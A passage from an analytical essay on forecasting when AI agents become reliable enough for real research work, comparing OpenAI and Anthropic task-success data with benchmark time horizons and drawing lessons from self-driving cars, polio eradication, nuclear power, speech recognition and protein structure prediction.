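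Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made the program about 1 and 1.5 percent faster. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also appeared to make gains, but careful checking showed that these were noise, so someone who paid for those runs without checking would have mistaken noise for improvement.

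The contest's maintainer estimated that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. That share is high, but most of the work cost more than a person's. The models also started from a program that people had already optimised for almost two years, so the test is weak evidence of how they would do on easier problems. Newer models may do better.

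Researchers at OpenAI seem to be well past the threshold for their own work. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). In another survey, of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. These were hypothetical choices by employees of a company that sells the product. But the median researcher's actual use of agents in October would have cost a customer $2,400 a day.

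They valued the agents this highly even though the agents failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person a few hours.

### How OpenAI estimates success on its own research

OpenAI published those success rates on 18 November 2026. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for those that would take four to eight.

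Researchers gave these tasks to agents in the course of their work, not as a test, so OpenAI has to work out the outcomes afterwards. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. It drew on a random 2 percent of conversations from January to July and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated the method for its November report, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so a forecaster should not combine the two reports' figures into one series.

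Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly distort the measured success rate. If a fifth of the tasks were uncertain and the agents succeeded on 46 percent of the others, the true rate could be anywhere from 37 to 57 percent. If the judging agent mistook some successes for failures, even a perfect agent would score below 100 percent, as it would on a benchmark with errors in its answer key.

It could also count failures as successes. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, researchers told OpenAI that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. In one public example, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model in October. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents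 finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

The requirement that nobody help is strict. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If the same was true in March under the newer method, agents with some help would have completed at least 26 percent of those tasks, compared with 13 percent without help. Whether the help is worth giving depends on how long it takes, as in the example of the $10 correction.

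The averages also combine very different kinds of work. The next table gives the success rates for five of these kinds between August and mid-October. Two of the figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
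| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

In broader categories, TechRadar gives success rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. The agents do worst at building systems that other people will depend on. Unnoticed mistakes probably do the most harm in those systems, so agents may need a higher success rate there than in the other categories before people can rely on them.

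### Extending the two series

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the rise from 23 to 46 percent in seven months is 1.05 units of log-odds, or 0.15 a month, close to the 0.14 from AISI's self-replication scores. If that rate continued, by early 2027 agents would complete 60 percent of tasks that take a person two to four hours. They would reach 90 percent in February 2028 and 99 percent in June 2029. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when agents on this curve would still fail at nearly one in ten of these tasks.

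The longer tasks give a reason to doubt the calculation. Success on them rose by 0.18 units a month. At that rate, it would reach 90 percent in 15 months and 99 percent in 28. The two curves would cross after about 14 months, at 87 percent, and agents would then do better on tasks of four to eight hours than on tasks of two to four, which is hard to believe. At least one of the trends will probably change before then, or the difference between their slopes is noise.

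Even if each kind of work followed its own logistic curve, the average of them would not. Suppose the tasks were split equally among monitoring training runs, launching them and writing code for serving models. OpenAI's success rates for the three would average 46 percent. If all three improved by 0.15 units a month, the average would reach 90 percent after 18 months and 99 percent after 34, only two months later than the single curve. But if serving code improved at half that pace, the average would take 28 months to reach 90 percent and 61 months to reach 99 percent. By then almost every remaining failure would be in serving code. The three rates are a poor sample of OpenAI's work, but any kind of work that improves more slowly than the rest delays the average in this way, and the delay is greatest as the average nears 100 percent.

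The mix of tasks can also change, as OpenAI warns. Suppose that agents always succeed on 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth to two fifths of their tasks, their average success rate rises from 36 to 47 percent even though the agents have not improved. This would happen if researchers learned which jobs to delegate. But researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder jobs, which would lower the average. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, so the averages could just as well understate the improvement.

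OpenAI could separate the two effects by testing every new model on the same sample of old tasks. Its data would then be a benchmark, with the advantages and some of the faults that benchmarks have.

Anthropic avoids part of this problem by measuring all of its AI research and development, not only the tasks that people delegate. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26 percent of that work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, weighted by how long each task would take a human. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The two companies' figures are not comparable, since Anthropic's share can rise when researchers delegate more, even if the agents' success rate stays the same. Anthropic also relies partly on Claude for the ratings.

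### Naam's comparison of benchmarks and company data

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the new company data contradict forecasts based on METR's time horizons. Benchmark designers favour well-defined tasks because they need ones that a program can mark as right or wrong. Naam thinks this makes AI systems look far more capable than they are in messy real work.

METR acknowledges many of these differences. In a list that Witkin quotes, it says that its tasks can all be scored automatically, that none involve working with or competing against other agents, and that few require careful use of a limited resource. Lee adds that in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well. An agent might be excellent at fixing a specified bug but mediocre at deciding which bug to fix.

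Naam tries to quantify the difference by comparing time horizons at 80 percent success on real work and on benchmarks. The real-work horizons come from OpenAI's November data and from figures Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The benchmark horizons are estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Forecasters use the ECI to estimate a model's METR horizon. Naam also makes the comparison with AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI rapidly takes over its own development.

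| Source of the longer horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's horizon | Ratio to Google's horizon | Lag if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 | 18–19 months |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 | 24–25 months |
| ECI estimate for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 | 25–27 months |

The last row starts from an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The first row better measures how much benchmarks exaggerate, because it compares the same models on both sides. The ratio of 133 also includes the difference between the models OpenAI's researchers used and the best models anywhere.

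OpenAI's two series lead to a figure similar to twelve minutes, even though the agents complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. If the tasks are taken to last 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, success falls from 46 to 35 percent over one doubling of length. That is a drop of 0.46 in log-odds, close to the slope of 0.405 for Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks. Extending the line to shorter tasks gives 50 percent success at 2.2 hours and 80 percent at 16 minutes.

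Naam also writes that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did. This claim is less certain. The same calculation for March gives an 80 percent horizon of 13 minutes, which suggests a rise of only about a quarter in seven months. But success fell more steeply with task length in March, and the estimated rise depends heavily on that slope. If both months had the same slope, halfway between the two, the horizon would have risen from 7 minutes to 28, doubling every three and a half months, which is about the pace METR reports. With only two success rates per month, we can't tell which estimate is right, though a shared slope made better predictions on METR's own data.

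### Three objections to the comparison

An addendum to Naam's article addresses three objections, including that ECI may not be the ideal measure. A small error in the index greatly changes the estimated horizon. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, each doubling corresponds to about 4 points. But the index would have to be off by about 21 points, or a year and a half of progress, to account for a 33-fold gap.

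A comparison without the index also shows a gap, though less precisely. GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes on METR's tasks in August 2025. OpenAI's researchers had much better models in October 2026, but the horizon on their real tasks was probably shorter than 25 minutes.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Naam could make little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not published success rates in the same detail. If Anthropic's models set the benchmark record, a lead by Anthropic could explain part of the ratio of 133. It can't explain the ratio of 33, because that ratio involves only OpenAI's models.

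The most serious objection to an 80 percent horizon is that some tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that does not exist, or to reproduce a result that was wrong. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but they remain in ordinary work. If 20 percent of tasks were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 80 percent, and an 80 percent horizon over all tasks would be almost useless as a measure of ability.

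OpenAI's figures can illustrate how much impossible tasks might matter. If the same share of tasks is impossible in both length ranges, dividing each success rate by the share of possible tasks gives the success rate on those tasks.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Success on possible tasks of 2–4 hours | Success on possible tasks of 4–8 hours | 80 percent horizon on possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
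| None | 46% | 35% | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 51% | 39% | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 58% | 44% | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 66% | 50% | 77 minutes |

Impossible tasks could therefore account for a large part of the gap, but probably not all of it. If OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes and the ratio is 33, the benchmark estimate for the same models is about 6.6 hours. Excluding impossible tasks would raise the real-work horizon that far only if they made up more than half of all tasks, and it seems unlikely that OpenAI's researchers give their agents that many impossible tasks. A person who took over the failed tasks could settle the question by recording how many were possible.

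If more than 1 percent of the tasks were impossible, the logistic forecast of 99 percent success in June 2029 could not come true. But for some impossible tasks, the correct response is to explain why the task can't be done. OpenAI would have to decide whether to count that as a success.

### Weak reliability and fast research

The blogger thezvi reads the same month's evidence very differently in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He emphasises METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, which he considers several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

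The finding about Anthropic does not refute Naam's finding about OpenAI and Google. METR measured how fast scores on clearly defined tasks were rising, and The Rundown AI notes that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. Naam's ratios are about the length of the tasks that agents can reliably complete at work.

Agents can also speed up research while failing often. Researchers can discard a failed experiment, and much of their code fails visibly when they run it. Their practical threshold is therefore closer to the 25 percent in the example with perfect checking than to the 90.5 percent with no checking. OpenAI's agents are above 25 percent even on four-to-eight-hour tasks. This does not show that they are close to working alone. OpenAI says they do not work alone, since people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

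### Adding time for the gaps

One method in the forecast behind AI 2027, "benchmarks and gaps," starts by fitting a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to estimate when the benchmark will saturate. It then adds time for each way that real research is harder than the benchmark.

The gaps between a benchmark and real work can add more uncertainty to a forecast than the fitted curve does. Suppose a forecaster expects the curve to saturate in 10 months, then adds 12 months for longer projects, 6 for large bodies of existing code and 6 for vague goals. The curve accounts for less than a third of the 34-month total. An error of half in the curve's estimate would change the forecast by 5 months, while it would grow by 24 months if all the gaps took twice as long as expected.

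Adding the gaps together also assumes that they close one after another. If agents improve at all three kinds of work at once, only the longest gap counts, and the forecast falls from 34 months to 22. Agents may also start closing the gaps before the benchmark saturates, which would shorten the forecast further.

Company data like OpenAI's could replace some of these guesses with measurements. If the 33-fold difference between benchmarks and real work stayed constant, and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach any given 80 percent horizon at work about 18 months after reaching it on benchmarks. If real-work horizons doubled only every 5 months, agents would need 25 months to make up the same difference, and the lag would grow for as long as benchmarks kept improving faster.

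## Self-driving cars: from finishing a course to dependable service

Developers of self-driving cars needed 18 months to go from completing 5 percent of a desert course to finishing it, and another 15 years to open a driverless taxi service to the public in one city.

### Two desert races

In March 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, offered $1 million for the fastest autonomous vehicle to complete a desert course in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles tried, and the best covered about 7 of the 142 miles, according to a Department of Defense report to Congress. That vehicle went off course on a mountain switchback and got stuck on a bank of earth, and DARPA disabled it after its front wheels caught fire, according to *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (Nagle, 2004).

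DARPA announced a second race the next day. In autumn 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course in Nevada, according to DARPA (2014), and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours.

The 5 percent of the course covered in 2004 was a poor measure of how much work remained, because a vehicle's run ends at the first mistake it can't recover from. If every mile carries the same risk, a vehicle that averages 7 miles between race-ending failures has about one chance in 150 million of finishing a 132-mile course. For a 60 percent chance, it must average 258 miles between failures, which is 37 times as far, or an improvement of about 1.6 nines.

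The teams could make such a gain in 18 months partly because the task was narrow: they had to handle one desert course without ordinary traffic, and a crash would at worst destroy a vehicle. They could also rebuild everything between races, and DARPA needed only one finisher from 195 entrants. If 20 vehicles each had an independent 12 percent chance of finishing, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one finished.

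The qualifying rounds were a better guide to the 2005 race than the 2004 result was. After watching them, DARPA's director, Tony Tether, predicted that the new vehicles would go far beyond the previous year's seven and a half miles, as quoted in R&D World's *It's Not a Mirage*.

### What companies expected on public roads

On public roads a car meets new situations every day, and it can't retry after hitting someone. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates are involved in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, according to Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Getting from 258 miles between failures to 265,000 takes three more nines. Getting to the human rate for crashes with serious injuries, about one in 4.8 million miles, takes more than four. (Leaving a desert track is a milder failure than an injury crash, so the real distance was probably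 somewhat shorter.)

Early targets left little time to make self-driving vehicles dependable. In 2000 Congress set the armed forces a goal of having one third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and they missed it. Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, planned to launch a large robotaxi service by the end of 2019, according to thevergetoday. It spent that year testing instead, and its cars averaged 12,221 miles between interventions by their safety drivers.

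Karpathy told Patel that he had a perfect Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 and thought then that the technology was very close. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix about six years later, in 2020, and added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

Two other programmes each closed after a single crash, and a curve of average reliability would not have predicted either closure. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise vehicle later dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut the programmes down. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that a backlash against technology that was not quite ready could stop the whole industry.

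### Miles between interventions

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every disengagement, which is when the safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The table covers eight years of Waymo's figures but omits some years. The 2017 and 2018 figures come from Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), and those for 2020 and 2021 are derived from rates given by techyes. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, calculated the last figure from state data.

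| Year | Waymo's miles per disengagement | Nines gained since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,600 | – |
| 2018 | 11,000 | 0.29 |
| 2020 | 30,300 | 0.73 |
| 2021 | 7,900 | 0.15 |
| 2025 | 19,200 | 0.54 |

The number of nines in a car's success rate depends on the unit used to measure it. One disengagement in 19,200 miles is a success rate of 99.995 percent per mile but 99.95 percent per ten-mile trip. An improvement adds the same number of nines in both units, because it reduces the failure rate by the same factor.

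Karpathy's guess of two or three nines in five years at Tesla works out to 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. Waymo needed about four years per nine between 2017 and 2020, and about fifteen over the whole period. Karpathy's rule is about the amount of work per nine, so these figures don't refute it. Testing it would require knowing how much effort Waymo put in each year, which the disengagement reports don't include.

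Extrapolating from this record can also go badly wrong. Had Waymo kept improving at its 2017 to 2020 pace, it would have reached about 500,000 miles per disengagement by 2025, 26 times the actual figure. In 2021, disengagements rose from 21 to 292 and the rate per mile nearly quadrupled, an increase too large to be chance. Waymo attributed it to the introduction of a new vehicle.

Waymo reported no driverless miles in California in 2021, but by 2024 it was driving 13.5 million a year in San Francisco alone, according to Teoh and colleagues. A forecaster who concluded in 2021 that progress had stopped would therefore also have been wrong.

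Disengagements are a poor measure of such progress. Companies report different things, as Robohub notes, and they can improve their figures by testing on easier streets. The rules also exclude driving under a deployment permit, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Once a company is confident enough to start a commercial service under such a permit, that service's miles are left out of the statistics. The DMV says that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Zoox reported 60,682 miles per disengagement in 2025, three times Waymo's figure, but it had only 20 disengagements, and the two companies may have tested under very different conditions.

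Most interventions by test drivers probably don't prevent anything serious. Waymo's driverless cars are in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, while its test drivers take over about 78 times in that distance. The DMV has proposed replacing disengagement counts with other measures, including hard braking, traffic violations and vehicles that get stuck.

### How many miles it takes to show a failure rate

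A company can build a very reliable car long before it can prove the car is reliable. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate a given failure rate.

If a car fails with probability F on each mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than F, the fleet has to drive far enough that a failure-free record would occur only 5 percent of the time at that rate:

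(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F.

American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate). A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show the cars to be safe before their release.

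The required distance is 3 / F, so each additional nine takes ten times as many miles to demonstrate as the last. By Karpathy's rule, it takes no more work to achieve, so demonstrated reliability falls further behind actual reliability with each nine. A flawless ten-mile ride like Karpathy's rules out only failure rates above about three per ten miles, and finishing the 132-mile race once rules out only rates above about one per 44 miles.

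The table applies the formula to the human crash rates that Waymo uses for comparison and to the national death rate. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in each of the first two quarters of 2026.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time at Waymo's 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | Under 2 days |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 26 days |
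| Death (US average) | 0.0109 | 275 million | 16 months |

One death raises the requirement from 275 to 435 million miles. Small improvements take far longer to prove. A fleet with a death rate 20 percent below the human one would need to drive roughly 5 billion miles to show any improvement, which would take 25 years at Waymo's pace.

The calculation also treats the fleet as a single unchanging driver. But companies update their software often, so a long record combines miles from many versions, and the newest version has driven only some of those miles.

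### The crash record in late 2026

Companies partly got around this problem by putting driverless cars on the road before they could prove much about death rates. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent below the rate for human drivers, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

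The second figure is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85 to 99 percent. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

These are company figures, but Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that their first comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. The mileage has since grown 38-fold, while the reduction in injury crashes has barely changed.

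Other drivers may be part of the reason. Of about 182 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, and the evidence suggests that the Waymo car was usually in front. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. If Waymo eliminated every injury crash except those 88, its reduction would rise from 82 to 91 percent. The reduction probably can't reach 100 percent as long as people drive most of the other cars.

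The best independent check comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Companies report many scrapes that ordinary drivers would not, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. This rate was 68 percent below the human rate, and the rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

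The judgements are subjective, the study is still a preprint, and the mileage figures come from Waymo. The results also varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though on few miles.

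Critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly reflect the benefits of automatic braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Newer cars with driver-assistance systems therefore explain little of the difference, though the study doesn't separate out sober, attentive drivers.

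Empty cars may also distort the comparison, because they carry nobody who could be hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In California, Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If the same were true everywhere and, in the worst case, filling the empty cars doubled the number of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be 1.34 per million miles, still 64 percent below the human rate.

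### Remote helpers and closed roads

Crash rates leave out many failures of a taxi service, such as when a car stops in the middle of a junction because its software fails to choose an action, leaving the trip unfinished but nobody hurt. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety figures can understate embarrassing traffic jams and unusual cases.

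Remote staff can help a stuck car. Karpathy suspects that they do more than passengers realise, and told Patel that companies may have "moved" the person out of sight instead of removing them. He added that he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system. Waymo's safety data cover crashes and miles but not how often its cars need remote help, so we can't tell from them what share of trips the software completes alone. Companies can start with less reliable software if they pay for remote help, just as they can if they pay for checks on an AI agent's work.

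Waymo also avoids some kinds of driving. Its crash comparisons exclude freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and its cars stay on roads it has mapped, according to Quartz (2026). None of the five areas gets much snow. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

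The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Officials in some large cities are reluctant to allow the service, citing traffic disruption and lost jobs. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not mileage, and most of Waymo's competitors don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

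### A late success within limits

Within these limits, driverless cars are now practical. Waymo runs more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 US cities, according to Clubic, and sells over 500,000 rides a week. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company plans to open in Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

The record of self-driving cars in the 2010s looks more like a delay than a plateau. Cruise never built the service it had planned for 2019, but Waymo opened one in 2020. Driverless miles in Phoenix then rose from 74,000 that year to 20.9 million in 2024. Growth has since slowed in the five areas covered by Waymo's safety data. Cars there drove about 120 million miles in 2025 and about 50 million in each of the first two quarters of 2026, with no clear rise between them. This could be an early sign of a plateau, or Waymo could be sending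 new cars to cities that the data don't yet include.

Karpathy would not call the problem solved. He uses "self-driving" to mean a world in which people no longer need a driving licence, and he doubts that Waymo's expensive cars are economical yet. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, roughly 15,000 times as many as Waymo at its 2026 pace.

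## Technologies that stalled before a practical threshold

Self-driving cars arrived years late. The campaign to eradicate polio and the expansion of nuclear power made fast early progress, then fell short of what their planners expected. Speech recognition and protein structure prediction barely improved for about a decade, until new methods restarted progress.

### Polio after the first 99 percent

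The usual measure of progress against polio is the number of people paralysed by wild poliovirus each year. The World Health Organization estimated 350,000 cases in 1988, when the global campaign began, and by about 2000 the number had fallen by about 99 percent. But the campaign's threshold was zero cases, because a virus that survives anywhere can return to countries that have eliminated it.

A fall of 99 percent is two nines in twelve years. At that pace, cases would have dropped from about 3,500 in 2000 to 35 in 2012 and to less than one in 2024. Instead, 2025 had 52 confirmed cases, 31 in Pakistan and 21 in Afghanistan, according to Herriman's *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (2026). The campaign needed about six years per nine before 2000 and about fourteen since. (This is approximate, because the early figures are estimates and the recent ones are confirmed cases.)

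The remaining cases are harder to prevent because they occur where vaccinators find it hardest to reach children. In Pakistan, transmission persists mainly in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa and around Peshawar, according to Herriman's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026), although four large campaigns this year each aimed to reach tens of millions of children. Suppose each campaign misses 5 percent of 45 million children. If the misses were random, only about 280 children would be missed all four times, but if every campaign missed the same children, the number would be 2.25 million. Repeating a campaign helps little when it misses the same children each time, and the same is true of rerunning an AI system that always fails the same tasks.

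The last infections are also hard to find, since only about one in 200 causes paralysis. By mid-August 2026, Afghan health workers had investigated 4,325 cases of sudden limb paralysis and found that wild polio had caused 19, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Records 4 New Polio Cases as 2026 Total Rises to 19* (2026). Sewage tests had detected the virus 58 times in Afghanistan and 118 times in Pakistan, which had only three confirmed cases by then. A forecaster who looked only at confirmed cases would have thought Pakistan was much closer to zero infections than it was.

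Progress against a virus can also reverse. Afghanistan had recorded 42 polio cases in 2026 by 23 October, twice as many as in all of 2025, and the health authorities blamed the return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). That count was already out of date, because the six newest patients had fallen ill between 25 August and 9 September, according to Herriman's *Afghanistan reports 6 wild poliovius cases in past week* (2026). Pakistan had confirmed at least six cases by then, so the two countries were close to their combined total for 2025 with more than two months left in the year.

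### Nuclear power and the forecasts of 1979

Nuclear power's share of world electricity rose from almost nothing in the 1960s to about 17 percent in the mid-1990s, then fell to about 9 percent. The threshold was economic, since nuclear power could keep gaining share only if new reactors were attractive enough for utilities to keep ordering them.

Marchetti and colleagues expected something like this threshold. They observed that a new energy source usually grows very fast at first because of outside money, which they called an "investment in faith". Growth then slows once the source has 2 or 3 percent of the market and has to pay its own way. Nuclear power had only about 2 percent of the world's primary energy in 1977, so they could not tell how fast it would grow after that. (Primary energy includes fuel for heating and transport, so nuclear's share of it is much smaller than its share of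 electricity.)

They therefore assumed that nuclear power would spread about as fast as coal, oil and gas had, taking roughly 100 years to go from 1 to 50 percent of primary energy. This gave a forecast of 6 percent in 2000, and a faster alternative gave 10 percent. The 6 percent forecast was about right, but the share soon began to decline. A logistic curve with the same speed would have reached 17 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2050, while the actual share in the mid-2020s was only about 5 percent.

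Nuclear power's early boost could lead to forecasts that were far too high. Extrapolating its initial growth in the United States produced a forecast of more than 60 percent of the electricity market in 2000. When Marchetti and colleagues assumed that growth would slow as it had for other sources, the forecast fell to about 30 percent. The actual share was about 20 percent.

Their model missed the decline because it lets a growing energy source keep growing until a newer one displaces it. It doesn't include construction costs, accidents or elections. They argued that politics mattered little, since energy sources had replaced one another smoothly through a century of political upheaval. Yet their report mentions a completed Austrian nuclear plant that stood idle because voters had rejected it in a referendum.

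Orders for new nuclear reactors fell sharply in many countries from the late 1970s. Construction costs had risen, and electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had planned for. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 strengthened public opposition. But reactors take years to build, so those already under construction kept raising nuclear power's share of world electricity for more than a decade. Someone tracking reactor orders could have predicted the peak long before the share stopped rising.

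Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen since the mid-1990s. Reactors generate more electricity than they did then, but total generation from all sources has roughly doubled. Reactors still work well, and France gets about two thirds of its electricity from them, so the limit was mainly that other countries were unwilling to pay for them.

The same method also gave wrong forecasts for older fuels. It projected that oil would virtually disappear as an energy source in West Germany by 2000, which led Marchetti and colleagues to ask what cars would run on.

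### Speech recognition between two methods

Researchers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. For many uses the threshold is the error rate of a professional transcriber, though a doctor who dictates notes and corrects them may accept more mistakes.

As with multi-step tasks, the success rate for whole sentences is much lower than for single words. If errors are independent, a system with a 5 percent word error rate gets 60 percent of ten-word sentences completely right, and it needs an error rate of 0.1 percent to get 99 percent right.

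Error rates for automatic recognition of conversational speech fell during the 1990s and hardly moved in the 2000s. The systems of that time cut a recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second and estimated how well each slice matched each sound of the language. They combined these estimates with the probabilities of different word sequences to find the most likely sentence. Researchers kept adding recordings and refining the statistics, but each refinement brought only a small gain.

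Speech recognition needed a better way to recognise sounds. The old statistical models depended on hand-chosen features of the recording and made poor use of the surrounding sound. Neural networks with many layers could learn useful features from a longer stretch of speech. Researchers had tried smaller networks in the late 1980s and 1990s without gaining a decisive advantage, partly because they lacked the computing power and training methods for large ones.

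Around 2010, speech recognition researchers began to replace the sound-matching step with deep neural networks and left most of the system unchanged. In 2011, Microsoft researchers reported about a third fewer errors on recorded telephone conversations. By 2017, Microsoft and IBM had reported word error rates of 5 to 6 percent on a widely used set of such recordings, close to the rates they measured for professional transcribers. That set had been in use for years, so the figures probably overstate how well the systems handled unfamiliar speakers and noisy rooms.

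When automatic transcription plateaued in the 2000s, there was already good evidence that its accuracy could improve, because people could transcribe the same recordings with far fewer errors. Extrapolating from a curve fitted to that decade would still have led to the conclusion that human-level transcription was decades away or would never arrive.

### Protein structure prediction from 60 to nearly 90

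A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In the CASP contests, held every two years, research groups have about three weeks to predict shapes that experimenters have just determined or will soon determine. The organisers favour difficult proteins, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, so the average protein is easier to predict than most in the contest.

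The main measure is a score called GDT_TS. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes it as the average of four percentages, the shares of a protein's backbone positions that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the correct place. If the shares are 20, 45, 80 and 95 percent, the score is 60. Such a prediction has most of the overall shape right but many details wrong. A score of 60 does not mean that the system predicted 60 percent of proteins correctly.

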